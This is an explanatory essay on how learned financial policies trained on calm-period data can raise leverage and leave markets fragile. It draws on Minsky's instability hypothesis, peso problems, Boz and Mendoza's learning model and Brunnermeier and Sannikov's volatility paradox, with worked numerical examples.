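# How AI policies trained in calm periods can cause crises they never saw

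## The question and the terms it needs

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, such as how much to lend, how much stock to order, or when to buy and sell. Engineers usually fit these rules to data from a particular period. A policy fitted to a calm period may borrow more, or keep smaller reserves, than one fitted to data that include a crisis. If the policy controls enough money, or if many firms run similar ones, those choices can leave the surrounding system weak enough to produce the kind of crisis missing from the data. Part of this question is an old one in economics, which is why financial crises tend to follow good years.

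A hypothetical example shows the sequence. A fund has $10 million of its own, borrows another $15 million and holds $25 million of bonds. It then trains a trading policy on five quiet years of prices, in which every loss was small and brief. The trained policy doubles the borrowing to $30 million and holds $40 million of bonds. Other funds train on much the same five years and get much the same result, which is correct for that data. Then modest bad news lowers the price by 3%. At the old level of borrowing, each fund would have lost 7.5% of its own money, but now it loses 12%. Lenders ask for repayment, all the funds sell the same bonds to raise the cash, and the price drops again. There are few buyers because the funds that usually buy are selling.

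Something similar happened in 1998, with people making the decisions. In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) describe how the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) bought bonds that were risky or hard to sell and bet against safer ones whose prices moved with them. The trades paid well for several years. Imitators crowded in, which narrowed the price gaps the trades profited from, and the calm encouraged everyone to borrow more, which narrowed the gaps further. In July 1998 the bank Salomon Brothers disbanded its own bond arbitrage desk. As traders unwound these positions, prices moved against everyone else who held them, and lenders demanded more collateral, which forced further sales. Because LTCM's traders were human, the case can't show whether a learned policy would have borrowed as much, but once the selling began, it made little difference whether a person or a policy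 had decided to borrow.

### Terms

The five quiet years in the invented case are a calm sample, meaning training data from a period with small fluctuations and no crisis. The usual measure of fluctuation is volatility, the standard deviation of returns over a stated period such as a day or a year.

Leverage is assets divided by equity, the owner's own capital. A fund with assets of 40 and equity of 10 has debts of 30 and leverage of 4. If the price of its assets falls by 1%, the assets lose 0.4 while the debt stays at 30, so equity drops from 10 to 9.6, a loss of 4%. The percentage loss of equity is the percentage price fall multiplied by leverage, so a 25% fall would wipe the fund out. Before the fund doubled its borrowing, its leverage was 2.5 and it could have survived any fall smaller than 40%. The 1% fall also raises leverage to 39.6 divided by 9.6, or about 4.1, although the fund has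 borrowed nothing new.

Slack is spare capacity, stock, cash or skill that sits unused in normal times and absorbs shocks. It looks like waste in data from a calm period. A fund that kept a tenth of its money in cash through the five quiet years would have earned less than its rivals, and the data would include no shock to show why the cash was useful.

Fragility is how much a system would lose from a shock of a given size, and a trigger is the event that starts a crisis in a fragile system. The funds in the example had become fragile over years before a one-day trigger started the crisis.

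Exogenous risk comes from shocks outside the system, while endogenous risk comes from the reactions of those inside it. Danielsson and Shin explain the difference with London's Millennium Bridge, which opened on 10 June 2000 and began to sway violently within moments. Walkers push slightly sideways with each step, and the pushes of a thousand people out of step should cancel out. But when the bridge moved, everyone adjusted their stance at once, which pushed it further. A gust of wind that starts the movement is exogenous, and the sway the walkers then add is endogenous. In later tests, the bridge's engineers found that the movement grew only slightly up to 156 walkers, then rose sharply with ten more. Readings taken with 150 people on the bridge would have been a calm sample and a poor guide to how it would move with 170.

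Danielsson and Shin name two conditions for endogenous risk: individuals react to their environment, and their actions change it. Markets meet both conditions, but traders can mostly ignore the second if they are small or their positions differ widely. This is one reason the risk goes unnoticed in ordinary times.

### Minsky's hypothesis

The best-known account of how calm turns into crisis is the financial instability hypothesis of the American economist Hyman Minsky. *The Financial Instability Hypothesis: An Interpretation of Keynes and an Alternative to "Standard" Theory* (Minsky, 1977) starts from an economy that is doing well but where people remember trouble. Borrowers and lenders insist on a margin of safety, or slack, so that income will cover debt payments even in a bad year. As the good years continue, firms repay their debts easily, and those that borrowed most prosper; in Minsky's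 phrase, "it paid to lever." Bankers and businessmen conclude that the old margins were too wide, and they accept thinner ones.

The extra debt pays for investment and raises asset prices. In Minsky's theory, which takes this point from the economist Michał Kalecki, investment also determines profits across the economy. Heavier borrowing therefore helps create the income that repays it, so the repayment record that persuades lenders to relax is partly a result of their own lending.

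*The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992) sorts borrowers into three kinds. Suppose a firm owes 100 and must pay 6 in interest and 10 in principal this year.

- In hedge finance, the firm's income covers everything due. It earns 18, say, and pays the 16.
- In speculative finance, income covers the interest but not the principal. The firm earns 8, pays the 6, and has to take out new loans to replace the ones falling due.
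- In Ponzi finance, income does not cover even the interest. The firm earns 4 and must sell assets or borrow more, so that its debts grow or its assets shrink while it stands still.

Minsky classified banks inconsistently. In his 1992 paper he called them typical hedge units, but in his 1977 article he wrote that a bank with demand and short-term deposits normally engages in speculative finance. The 1977 classification fits the definitions, since such a bank depends on replacing its deposits, and the 1992 statement looks like a slip.

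Success moves borrowers down this list partly by choice, as they accept thinner margins. Rising interest rates can also move them involuntarily. A speculative borrower relies on refinancing at a bearable rate as well as on its customers, so a rate rise can turn it into a Ponzi borrower overnight. Minsky's 1992 paper states the result as two "theorems": an economy is stable under some financing regimes and unstable under others, and long prosperity moves it from the first kind to the second. The way back is faster. According to the 1977 article, lenders can spend years testing how much debt the market will bear and then revise their view quite suddenly when something goes wrong.

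Minsky also developed the hypothesis in two books, *John Maynard Keynes* (1975) and *Stabilizing an Unstable Economy* (1986). According to the Levy Economics Institute's summary, the earlier book argues that calm in the ordinary economy breeds fragility in finance. *Minsky Crisis*, another summary from the institute, adds that when governments cushion a crash, they reward the behavior that led to it. Minsky gave figures for such a cushion in *Finance and Profits*, an essay on American business cycles. Between 1973 and 1975, in the deepest US recession since the war, investment fell by about $29 billion, while the federal deficit grew by about $64 billion and the retained earnings of business rose by $36 billion. A lending policy fitted to those years would learn that a severe recession does little harm to a borrower's cash flow. The earnings alone would not show that the deficit was responsible.

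### Moods or learning

The main objection to applying Minsky's theory to machines is that he described changing moods without a formal model. Pressman (2018), in *Hyman Minsky and behavioral finance*, traces the instability to human psychology: optimism leads to risky loans, their repayment increases optimism, and herd behavior adds to the effect. Tymoigne (2006), in *The Minskyan System, Part I*, reports that Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the Federal Reserve, was among those who took the theory to rest on irrational behavior. A fitted rule does not feel euphoria, so if that reading is right, the worry about AI mostly goes away.

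Tymoigne thinks the reading is wrong. In Minsky's account, euphoria arrives late and passes quickly, so it can't explain a weakening that takes years. A history of successes drives the weakening by putting more favorable data into each lending decision. Competition also contributes. Tymoigne quotes a 1960s bank economist who advised clients to stick with the majority, since a bank that loosened its standards more slowly than the others would lose business.

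Guzman and Howitt (2015), in *Learning, Expectations, and the Financial Instability Hypothesis*, make the point precise. They grant that a theory built on arbitrary changes of mood explains instability too easily. So they model an economy whose growth is subject to both lasting and passing shocks, and ask how a long run of steady, high growth affects three kinds of forecaster. The first already knows the true probabilities, so calm doesn't change its estimate of risk, and Minsky's mechanism fails. The second sees only total growth and uses Bayesian statistics to work out which shocks will last. It comes to believe that the economy has become permanently steadier. The third uses a cruder rule that would take a few lines of code. It gives each new observation less and less weight while recent forecast errors are small, and returns to a fixed weight when errors grow large. Its expectations settle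 down in the same way.

A policy trained on a calm sample resembles the forecasters who learn, unless its designers supply the probability of a crisis from another source. It is less certain that its beliefs would affect its borrowing as people's beliefs do. Guzman and Howitt prove their results for expectations, then rely on the standard finding that people who save against uncertainty save less when they perceive less of it. That finding applies to a machine only if its objective makes it behave the same way.

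As for the missing model, Minsky helped to write one. Delli Gatti, Gallegati and Minsky (1994), in *Financial Institutions, Economic Policy and the Dynamic Behavior of the Economy*, set out nine equations for profits, investment, debt and interest. In one of them the firms' leveraging ratio *b*, which governs how far they stretch their retained earnings to pay for investment, depends on the previous period's profits:

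*b*(*t*) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ · arctan(profits(*t* − 1))

The arctangent is a curve that rises and then flattens. The constant *b*₀ represents the firms' preference for staying liquid. A critic could call that preference a mood, but it stays fixed while leverage rises with profits. The rule that sets leverage is a policy in the machine-learning sense, with last period's profits as the observation and leverage as the action. *A reconsideration of Minsky's financial instability hypothesis* (Bhattacharya, Goodhart and colleagues, 2015) later presented a model in which investors update their expectations rationally during good times, take on more leverage and riskier projects, and default more heavily when a downturn comes. The objection about mood still has some force against Minsky's prose, but little against these models.

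### The weak claim and the strong claim

This literature tends to conflate two claims. The weak claim is that a policy makes the system fragile, so an outside trigger does more damage. The strong claim is that the policy also creates the trigger.

The invented case supports only the weak claim, because the bad news came from outside. The strong claim needs a case without that news. In that case, the funds keep borrowing until lenders run short of money and raise their rates. One fund's bonds then earn less than its loan costs, so it sells some, and the sale is the shock that hits the other funds. The 1994 model includes the first part of this process, since its interest rate rises with total debt unless the central bank makes credit easier.

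Minsky held both claims. In his 1977 article, he argued that the economy generates a fragile financial structure and that the normal working of markets in the boom then sets off the crisis. In his 1992 paper, he stated that the theory does not rely on exogenous shocks. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand make only the weak claim, since they treat the seeds of volatility as exogenous and attribute much of its size to feedback inside the system. Bhattacharya and colleagues also support the weak claim by showing that the crisis is worse when a downturn arrives. Delli Gatti and colleagues find that the answer depends on parameter values. Their kind of model fluctuates in some cases only because random disturbances hit it, and in others it generates its own waves.

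A simulation could separate the weak claim from the strong one by running the same market with the same outside shocks, once with the policy and once without. If the weak claim is true, the same shock causes larger losses in the run with the policy. For the strong claim to be true, that run must also produce a crisis when the outside shocks are switched off. The claims are harder to tell apart in real markets, because a very small shock is enough to push a very fragile system into crisis. Danielsson and Shin wrote of 1998 that it was only a matter of time before some small outside shock sent the system into reverse.

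Both claims differ from ordinary distribution shift, in which a model receives data unlike its training data because the world has changed for reasons unrelated to the model. Suppose a factory's policy for buying gas was fitted to mild winters and is now used in a hard one. The winter would have been just as cold without the policy, and older weather records would have helped. For the funds, older prices came from a market without their policies in it, so a longer record may still not show what happens when all of them sell. Danielsson and Shin compare the two situations to roulette, where the bets do not affect the wheel, and poker, where the outcome depends on the other players. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010) gives a mathematical version in which perceived risk determines what traders do, their actions determine actual risk, and the market is in equilibrium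 only where perceived and actual risk agree. Machine-learning researchers study the general problem, in which the data respond to the deployed model, as performative prediction.

A crisis that fits the weak claim is easy to mistake afterward for ordinary shift, because there will always be a real outside event to blame. The way to tell them apart is to compare what the event did with what it would have done to the system before the policy changed it.

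A calm sample can lead to a crisis by either route only if four things happen in sequence, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Low estimated risk: the policy infers from its calm sample that large losses are rarer or smaller than they are. This fails if its designers give it sound crisis odds from another source.
2. Greater exposure: the policy responds by borrowing more or keeping less slack. A fixed limit on leverage can block this. The step also lies behind the economists Brunnermeier and Sannikov's volatility paradox, in which endogenous risk persists even as exogenous risk falls towards zero.
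3. A changed system: the exposure is large enough, or common enough, to alter how prices, credit or supplies respond to a shock. One small fund among many with different positions does not manage this.
4. Amplified losses: when a shock comes, from outside or inside, the policies' reactions add to it. If others still have cash and are willing to buy, the fall may stop there.

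## What a policy learns from a calm sample

A calm sample leaves out rare bad states, the effect of the policy's own trades on prices, and the market conditions that arise when everyone is heavily in debt. Collecting more data from calm periods does not fill these gaps.

### Crises that happened not to occur

Suppose a market has a 1% chance of crisis each month, regardless of what happened in earlier months. The chance of 60 months without a crisis is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55. A five-year sample from this market will more often than not contain no crisis, even if the data were collected correctly.

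The simplest estimate of the monthly chance of a crisis is the number of crises divided by the number of months, which here is zero. But the true chance could be higher. If it were *p*, 60 crisis-free months would occur with probability (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. This is the 95% upper bound on the monthly chance, so five years without a crisis are compatible with a market that has a 45% chance of crisis in any given year. Lowering the bound to 1% a month would take 298 crisis-free months, or nearly 25 years.

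Melvin Hinich of the University of Texas at Austin set a stricter standard. He argued that for all observers to estimate the odds precisely, the sample must last at least ten times as long as the average gap between occurrences of the rarest important event. If that event has a 1% chance of occurring each month, the average gap is 100 months, so the sample would have to run for 83 years. Hinich's calculation assumes that the odds stay the same throughout.

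Recording the same five years in finer detail doesn't help. Daily prices give about 1,260 observations instead of 60, and a sharper estimate of volatility, but still no crises. Adding a thousand more bonds doesn't help either if a crisis would hit them all together. An engineer can also make things worse by starting the sample just after the last crash, on the grounds that the market has changed since. If someone picked the months for being quiet, the 5% bound no longer holds, and even 300 quiet months put no limit on the chance of a crisis.

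A longer history would help if past crises were similar enough to count together, but De Scheemaekere, Oosterlinck and Szafarz (2014) give reasons to doubt that they are. Any estimate of how often crises happen depends on which past episodes one treats as the same kind of event, which is known as the reference class problem. They add that economists tend to fit their idea of a crisis to the latest one and to leave out crises that were averted. An averted crisis may look like calm in a price series, even though it is good evidence that the market was fragile.

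A low estimate of volatility also makes later losses look nearly impossible. Project Syndicate's *Black Swans of August* recalls that managers at LTCM in 1998, and at most major banks in 2008, defended themselves by calling the crash a "7-standard deviation event". It argues that a model giving a crisis such tiny odds must be wrong, and the arithmetic supports this. If daily price changes follow the normal distribution, a fall of at least seven standard deviations happens about once in 3 billion years of trading. But if true volatility has tripled since the model was fitted, the same fall is only 2.3 standard deviations, and a fall at least that large happens about one day in a hundred.

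### Prices from a market without the policy

Historical prices come from a market in which the policy was not trading. Suppose the fund from the opening example trains its policy by replaying recorded bond prices. In the replay, the policy can sell all $40 million of bonds at the latest recorded price, because its sales don't change the recorded prices. In the live market, the fund has to find buyers for that many bonds, and they will probably pay less.

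The fund's own trading log would help a little, since it shows how far the price moved when the fund sold $1 million or $2 million on an ordinary day. But anyone estimating how far a $40 million sale would move the price on a bad day has to assume a formula, which they can't test with the calm data.

The sample also lacks high leverage across the market, for a related reason: the funds in the example doubled their borrowing only after they had trained on it. During the five quiet years, lenders could have tolerated the losses from a 3% price drop, and the price could have recovered. After the extra borrowing, the same drop sets off the demands for repayment. A policy that observes only prices receives the same input in both cases, even though the outcomes differ.

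The policy could take other funds' debts as an extra input. But those debts would have stayed within a narrow range in the calm sample, so the policy would have to extrapolate beyond it. Data from past crises would help only partly, because those markets had different debts and different traders.

If the odds of a rare crisis stay the same, a policy could eventually learn them by observing the market for long enough. But however long it observes, it can't learn the effect of its own trading from a market where it doesn't trade, or what happens when everyone is highly leveraged from one where leverage is low.

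### From a low estimate to a large position

The standard rule for sizing an investment comes from portfolio theory. It assumes an investor who likes expected return and dislikes variance, which is volatility squared. Let *w* be the position as a multiple of the investor's own wealth, *e* the expected excess return (the return above what a safe deposit pays), σ the volatility and γ the investor's risk aversion, a number that sets how much variance counts against return. The investor chooses *w* to maximise

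*we* − ½γ*w*²σ²

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives

*w* = *e* / (γσ²)

With an excess return of 4%, risk aversion of 2 and volatility of 20%, the position is 0.04 / (2 × 0.04), or 0.5. The investor puts half their wealth into the asset and keeps the rest in the deposit. Halving the volatility estimate to 10% quadruples the position to 0.04 / (2 × 0.01), or 2, so the investor borrows a dollar for every dollar of their own.

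A calm sample also distorts the expected return. Suppose a market's calm months match the second case, with a 4% excess return and 10% volatility a year, but each month also has a 1% chance of a crisis in which the price falls by 20%. Averaged over all months, the excess return is only about 1.6% a year, and volatility is about 12%. The correct position is 0.53, about a quarter of the position of 2 calculated from the calm sample. In a crisis, the larger position loses 40% of the investor's wealth and the smaller one about 11%.

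Correcting the volatility but not the 4% would only reduce the position to 1.35. Most of the mistake in this example comes from treating the whole 4% as profit, when much of it is payment for bearing the risk of the crisis. A risk department that responds to a quiet period by adding a few points to its volatility estimate would not correct that part of the mistake.

A policy trained with a reward for return and a penalty for variance should end up close to this rule, even if it doesn't contain the formula. If the reward is for return alone, nothing in the training keeps leverage at 2, and the policy will borrow until it meets a limit. The rule also takes prices and loan terms as given, so it doesn't by itself determine how much leverage a whole market of such investors ends up with.

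### The peso problem

Economists call the missing crisis a peso problem, after the Mexican currency. Mexico fixed the peso to the dollar from 1954 until August 1976, when it let the peso fall. Before the fall, peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits, which makes sense as payment for the risk of devaluation. But that risk didn't show up in the exchange rate while it was fixed, so the extra interest looked like a free profit that savers were foolishly leaving alone.

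*Peso Problems*, a discussion paper from the Financial Markets Group in London, defines the term more generally as a situation where the distribution of shocks to an economy might suddenly change, and that possibility affects what rational people expect. Prices can then look irrational to anyone who studies a period when the change didn't happen.

Danthine (1999) examined how much difference such a possibility makes by adding a very small chance of a depression to a standard model of the business cycle. The usual post-war data contain no depression, but expecting one can affect what rational people do, and therefore affect the market. *Peso Problems in the Estimation of the C-CAPM* examines how a catastrophe missing from the sample affects estimates of the consumption-based capital asset pricing model (C-CAPM), which explains asset returns by how they move with people's spending. Economists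 who fit this model to real data often get implausible values for risk aversion and patience. The paper finds that these values are not puzzling if investors expected a catastrophe that did not occur in the sample.

In these cases the investors know about the danger, but the economist who later studies the data doesn't. A policy trained on a calm sample doesn't know about it either, but unlike the economist it trades, and it would have kept its money in pesos.

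The extra return can also alert a designer to risks missing from the data. If an asset pays more than its measured volatility seems to justify, other investors may fear an event that the sample doesn't contain, and the designer could use the extra return to estimate how likely that event is. This works only while investors who fear the event hold enough of the money. If most of the money follows policies trained on the calm sample, those policies will bid up the price and shrink the extra return, leaving the designer with less evidence of the risk.

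### Learning the odds of a credit regime

Guzman and Howitt's forecasters came to expect less risk after a calm period, but Guzman and Howitt did not work out how much more people would then borrow. Boz and Mendoza (2010), in *Financial Innovation, the Discovery of Risk, and the U.S. Credit Crisis*, traced the effects of similar learning on debt and land prices. Their later version, Boz and Mendoza (2014) in the *Journal of Monetary Economics*, has the same mechanism and pattern of boom and collapse. The figures below come from the 2010 version.

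In the model, households can borrow up to a fixed fraction of the value of their land. Under tight credit the limit is 64 cents per dollar of land, based on US data from before 1997. Under easy credit it is 93 cents, based on data from the end of 2006. Easy credit arrives in 1997 with new financial products such as credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default. Households know that credit could tighten again and what the lower limit would be, but they don't know the odds because the new system has no history.

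So the households count quarters to estimate how likely easy credit is to end. They begin with a weak guess, worth 0.3 of an observation for each outcome (easy credit continues or ends), and update it each quarter by Bayes' rule. After *n* quarters of easy credit, they put the chance that it ends next quarter at 0.3 / (*n* + 0.6). After 40 such quarters, from 1997 to the end of 2006, that is 0.7%. Boz and Mendoza set the true chance at 3.6%, which makes an easy-credit period last about seven years on average. At that rate, a run of 40 good quarters has a probability of 0.24, so a sample this misleading is not especially unusual.

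The households also learn nothing in the good years about how long tight credit would last, since they can learn that only by living through it. Their estimate of the chance that one tight quarter is followed by another stays at its starting value of 0.5, while the true figure is 0.964. At 0.5 a spell of tight credit would last two quarters on average, but at 0.964 it lasts about seven years, so the households underestimate how long trouble would last as well as how likely it is.

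Boz and Mendoza compared these households with others who know the true odds. The changes below are in percentage points of GDP. The boom runs from the end of 1996 to the end of 2006, and the bust covers the next eight quarters.

| | US data | Households that learn | Households that know the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, boom | +35.5 | +24.6 | +8.3 |
| Land value, boom | +28.0 | +14.7 | −2.5 |
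| Debt, bust | −2.3 | −27.8 | −12.2 |
| Land value, bust | −14.9 | −14.6 | +1.3 |

Learning roughly triples the rise in debt only when the borrowing limit rises with land prices. In another version of the model, Boz and Mendoza let households learn but based the borrowing limit on a fixed land price. Debt then rose by only 8.7 points, hardly more than with known odds. Optimism produced the large debts by raising land prices, which let households borrow more. This suggests that a learned policy's low estimate of risk does much more harm where rising prices also relax the borrowing limit.

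The model fits the data less well in the bust. It matches the fall in land values, but households in the model cut their debt by nearly 28 points in two years, while American households cut theirs by about 2. The model also reproduces only part of the boom, with 69% of the rise in debt and 53% of the rise in land values, and Boz and Mendoza accept that reckless lending and weak supervision also contributed.

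The estimate depends a good deal on the strength of the initial guess. Boz and Mendoza chose a weight of 0.3 so that the model would match the extra return on mortgage securities in 1997. With a weight of 1, 40 good quarters would give an estimated chance of a switch of 2.4%, much closer to the truth. A single bad quarter also raises the estimate. With the original weight, 40 continuations and one switch give 3.1%, more than four times the figure without the switch. In a long simulation by Boz and Mendoza, a later boom of about 40 quarters produced less optimism than a first one of 30, because the households had already seen easy credit end.

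A policy trained only on the boom would be worse off than these households, because its data would contain no evidence that a tight-credit regime exists. The model is also simpler than the AI case, since Boz and Mendoza impose the switch to tight credit from outside and the households' debts don't affect when it comes. The model therefore supports the weak claim, that learning from good years makes a shock do more damage, but doesn't test the strong claim, that such learning can help cause the shock.

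Investors also learn from good times in Bhattacharya and colleagues' model of Minsky's hypothesis, but the model adds a problem similar to the policy's missing price impact. Investors can default, and defaults affect borrowing costs. Each investor ignores this when deciding how much risk to take, because one investor's effect is small. Together they take more risk than they would if each accounted for that effect. Better estimates of the odds would not fix this, because even an investor with perfect estimates would ignore the cost to everyone else. A policy trained to maximise one fund's profit has the same gap in its objective.

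### Testing fixed policies under imposed shocks

Researchers have also tested policies designed for calm conditions in rougher ones. Lorig (2026), in *Optimal Control of the Ethena Yield-Bearing Stablecoin*, studied a policy for Ethena, a system that issues a cryptocurrency meant to stay at one dollar. Ethena buys ether, another cryptocurrency, and sells an equal amount of ether futures, so gains and losses from changes in ether's price cancel out. It earns a reward on the ether it holds and, when the futures cost more than ether, also collects payments from traders betting on a rise. The main risk is that the price gap between the two, called the basis, moves against Ethena.

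Lorig derived a formula for how fast to buy or sell, given the current basis and the size of the position. He computed its coefficients once, with the volatility of the basis at a calm level, and ran the resulting policy on 10,000 simulated paths at that level, double that level and triple that level. Average final wealth was 0.167 in calm conditions, 0.181 at double volatility and 0.212 at triple. The share of paths that ended in a loss rose from 0.05% to 4.7% and then 11.0%.

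The average rose because the policy buys faster when the basis is wide, and larger swings give it wider gaps to profit from. The chance of a loss also grew more than two-hundredfold, but anyone who judged the policy only by its average result would conclude that turbulence was good for it.

The test is also weaker evidence about calm calibration than it seems. In Lorig's equations, the volatility of the basis does not enter the coefficients that define the policy, so recomputing them at triple volatility would give the same policy unless the user also raised the separate penalty on large positions. Lorig notes that this penalty can stand for risk aversion multiplied by variance. On that reading, tripling volatility should make the penalty nine times as large, but the test left it unchanged. The test therefore omits the link from low measured volatility to large positions that drives the standard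 position rule. Lorig also chose the parameters by hand rather than fitting them to real data from a calm period.

In *Law-Strength Frontiers and a No-Free-Lunch Result for Law-Seeking Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang (2025) tested policies trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to maximize a reward, in this case trading profit. The market consisted of implied volatility surfaces, which show how much movement option prices imply for each strike price and expiry date. A program generated the surfaces, a neural network learned to imitate the program, and the policies trained in the network's simulated market. Zhang then quadrupled the long-term part of the variance and doubled the short-term part, without retraining the network or the policies.

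The policy trained on profit alone again improved on average while its bad outcomes got worse. Its average result went from a loss of 0.0022 per step to a gain of 0.0016, but its average loss in the worst 5% of steps grew from 0.026 to 0.042. The policy was poor to begin with, since a strategy that never traded earned about 0.019 per step in both conditions. Zhang trained each version only once, so a second training run might give different numbers.

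In both studies, the researcher sets the size of the shock regardless of what the policy does. A policy with ten times the position would have faced the same rise in volatility. Such a test can measure how a policy copes with a more volatile market, which is useful to its owner, but not whether the policy made the market more volatile.

Lorig's model comes closer to testing whether a policy can cause a crisis, because the policy's trades move prices. Buying narrows the basis, which reduces the policy's future income. But the effect fades, and the basis drifts back to a long-run level that the policy can't change. Lorig points out that this is unrealistic for Ethena, which supplies a large share of the money in this trade, and suggests letting the long-run level fall as the position grows. Growth would then reduce the income the policy depends on. Volatility would still be fixed, though, and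 the test would need it to depend on the position as well.

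## Why lower risk leads to higher leverage

The position rule in the previous section sets how much one investor holds when prices move in a known way. Across a whole market, though, price movements depend on how much everyone has borrowed. *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* (Brunnermeier and Sannikov, 2014) solves for borrowing and price movements together. The investors in its model know how crises happen and how likely they are, yet they still borrow more when conditions are calmer. Teaching a policy about crises may therefore reduce the danger less than one would hope.

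### Experts, households and the cushion

The model has two kinds of people, experts and households. Both can own capital, such as machines and buildings, but experts produce more with it. In the paper's main example, a unit of capital produces 0.11 units of output a year for an expert and 0.07 for a household. Capital would be worth 1.2 per unit if experts could always hold all of it, and 0.8 if households had to hold it forever. The market price stays between these values.

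Experts buy capital with their own money and loans from households at 5% interest. They can't raise money by selling shares. Brunnermeier and Sannikov justify this assumption with the standard argument that managers work harder when their own money is at stake. Random shocks make all capital more or less productive at once, so nobody can avoid them by diversifying. The size of these shocks, called exogenous risk, is 10% a year in the main example.

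A single number, the experts' share of total wealth, describes the state of the economy. When experts hold all the capital, their leverage is 1 divided by this share, so a share of 0.25 means leverage of 4. Because experts have borrowed, they lose a larger fraction of their wealth in a bad shock than households do, and their share falls. If their share falls far enough, they sell capital to households, who pay less for it because they will produce less with it.

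Experts choose how large a cushion to keep by deciding when to pay profits out to themselves. They prefer to spend earlier than households do, but a dollar kept in the business can be worth more than a dollar spent. After heavy losses across the economy, capital is cheap, so experts who still have money can earn high returns on it. As experts grow richer, they bid up the price of capital and this advantage shrinks. Eventually a dollar in the business is worth exactly as much as a dollar spent, and experts pay out anything they earn beyond that point. In the main example, they reach that point when they own 46.8% of all wealth, which means leverage of 2.1. The economy tends to return there after small shocks, so it is the model's normal state.

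### Why a small loss does little and a large one a lot

The damage from a shock depends on leverage and on how far the price falls when experts lose money. Suppose experts hold all the capital with leverage of 4, and a shock destroys 1% of it. The experts lose 4% of their equity, while total wealth falls by 1%, so their share of total wealth falls by about 3%.

Now suppose the price of capital falls by 0.1% for each 1% fall in that share. The price drops by 0.3%, which is a new loss on the same assets. That loss lowers the price by another 0.09%, and so on. If *L* is leverage and ε is the price response, which is 0.1 here, each round of losses is φ times as large as the one before, where

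φ = ε(*L* − 1)

Over all rounds, an initial loss of 1% grows to a total of 1 / (1 − φ) percent. With φ at 0.3, the total is 1.43%. With leverage of 8 and the same price response, φ would be 0.7 and the total 3.3%. If φ reached 1, the losses would not shrink from one round to the next.

In the normal state, ε is zero. Experts there have been paying out their surplus, so they can absorb a small loss by paying out less. They don't need to sell anything, and the price doesn't change. Brunnermeier and Sannikov prove that endogenous risk is zero at this point. Below it, experts have already stopped their payouts, so a further loss makes them less willing to hold capital and the price falls. Endogenous risk rises steeply as experts approach the point where they start selling to households. In the main example, the total volatility of capital is 10% in the normal state and peaks at 16.6%.

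The result that amplification is exactly zero near the normal state assumes that experts care only about average returns. Brunnermeier and Sannikov also solve a version with risk-averse experts, in which this amplification is small but not zero. It still jumps once experts start selling to households.

Data from a calm period in this economy would come from near the normal state. An engineer could use it to measure how prices respond to losses and find almost no response, even with correct statistics.

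Earlier economists had doubted that this kind of feedback could do much damage. Narayana Kocherlakota pointed out in 2000 that, in the existing models, the economy was certain to recover after a shock. If buyers know that the price will return to its old level, a small discount is enough to attract them, so the price never falls far. In Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model, more bad shocks may follow the first, and the price could fall as far as 0.8. Buyers who fear this want a much larger discount. The maximum endogenous risk therefore depends mainly on how little the capital is worth to households, and it rises when households are less productive.

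### As exogenous risk falls

Brunnermeier and Sannikov then lower the exogenous risk and solve the model again. Experts respond by paying out more of their profits and keeping a thinner cushion. Their leverage in the normal state rises from 2.1 when exogenous risk is 10% to 3.0 at 5%, 6.4 at 1% and 10.1 at 0.1%.

The table shows the effects on stability. Maximum endogenous risk is the most volatility that price reactions ever add, and maximum amplification is that figure divided by the exogenous risk. The crisis region is where households hold some of the capital, a misallocation because experts would produce more with it. Times are in years, assuming the model's interest rate is annual.

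| Exogenous risk | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum endogenous risk | 6.64% | 6.69% | 6.51% | 6.36% | 6.33% |
| Maximum amplification | 0.66 | 1.34 | 6.5 | 31.8 | 63.2 |
| Expected time from normal state to crisis region | 24.2 | 31.8 | 26.4 | 9.4 | 3.1 |
| Share of time with any capital misallocated | 14.16% | 6.8% | 3.35% | 3.12% | 3.14% |
| Share of time with over half misallocated | 6.74% | 2.15% | 0.47% | 0.28% | 0.31% |

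The top row shows the volatility paradox. Exogenous risk falls by a factor of 100 but the maximum endogenous risk barely changes, so amplification rises about a hundredfold. The worst-case value of φ in the formula above rises from 0.40 to 0.98, which means each round of losses is nearly as large as the one before.

The table only partly supports the common summary of this result, "stability is destabilizing", a phrase associated with Minsky. When exogenous risk falls from 10% to 1%, the share of time with misallocated capital drops by three-quarters, and the share with more than half of capital misallocated drops by over nine-tenths. Maximum total volatility also falls, from 16.6% to 7.5%. A government that could make this change would be right to do so. Below 1%, reducing exogenous risk further no longer reduces the time spent in crisis, but this doesn't show that calm makes things worse.

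As risk falls, the expected time to reach a crisis also changes direction. It first rises from 24.2 to 31.8 years, because the smaller shocks matter more than the thinner cushion. It then falls to 3.1 years as the thinner cushion comes to matter more. The calmest economy seems to have frequent but mostly short crises, since it reaches the crisis region every few years but spends only about 3% of its time there.

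*Risky low-volatility environments and the stability paradox* (Mendo, 2020) builds on this model and reaches a similar view of its limits. Calmer fundamentals increase amplification, but not by enough to make ordinary fluctuations larger. Mendo finds that the economy becomes less stable because it is more exposed to panics, in which lenders suddenly lose confidence in the experts. A panic can succeed only if the experts couldn't repay their debts even after selling all their assets to households. With leverage of 2, the price would have to fall by more than half, but with leverage of 10 a fall of just over 10% would be enough.

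This creates periods in which output is steady and asset prices are high, yet a panic could bankrupt the experts. As outside shocks get smaller, the economy in Mendo's model spends more time in such periods and less in safe ones. The risk of panic doesn't change the price of capital, because lenders bear any losses beyond the experts' own money and the risk reduces the experts' and households' demand for capital equally. Everyone in the model knows that panics can happen, but a policy that learned only from prices and output couldn't learn this.

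### When borrowing has a cost

The steep rise in leverage depends on the interest rate staying the same however much experts borrow, as it does in the main example, where they always pay 5%. Brunnermeier and Sannikov also consider experts who can suffer individual disasters as well as the shocks that hit everyone. Lenders then have to spend money checking whether a borrower who defaults has really lost the capital, and they pass on the expected cost in the interest rate. Suppose this adds one percentage point to the cost of borrowing for each unit of leverage above 1. As exogenous risk falls from 10% to 0.01%, leverage in the normal state then rises only from 1.40 to 1.41, compared with 2.1 to 10.8 without the extra cost.

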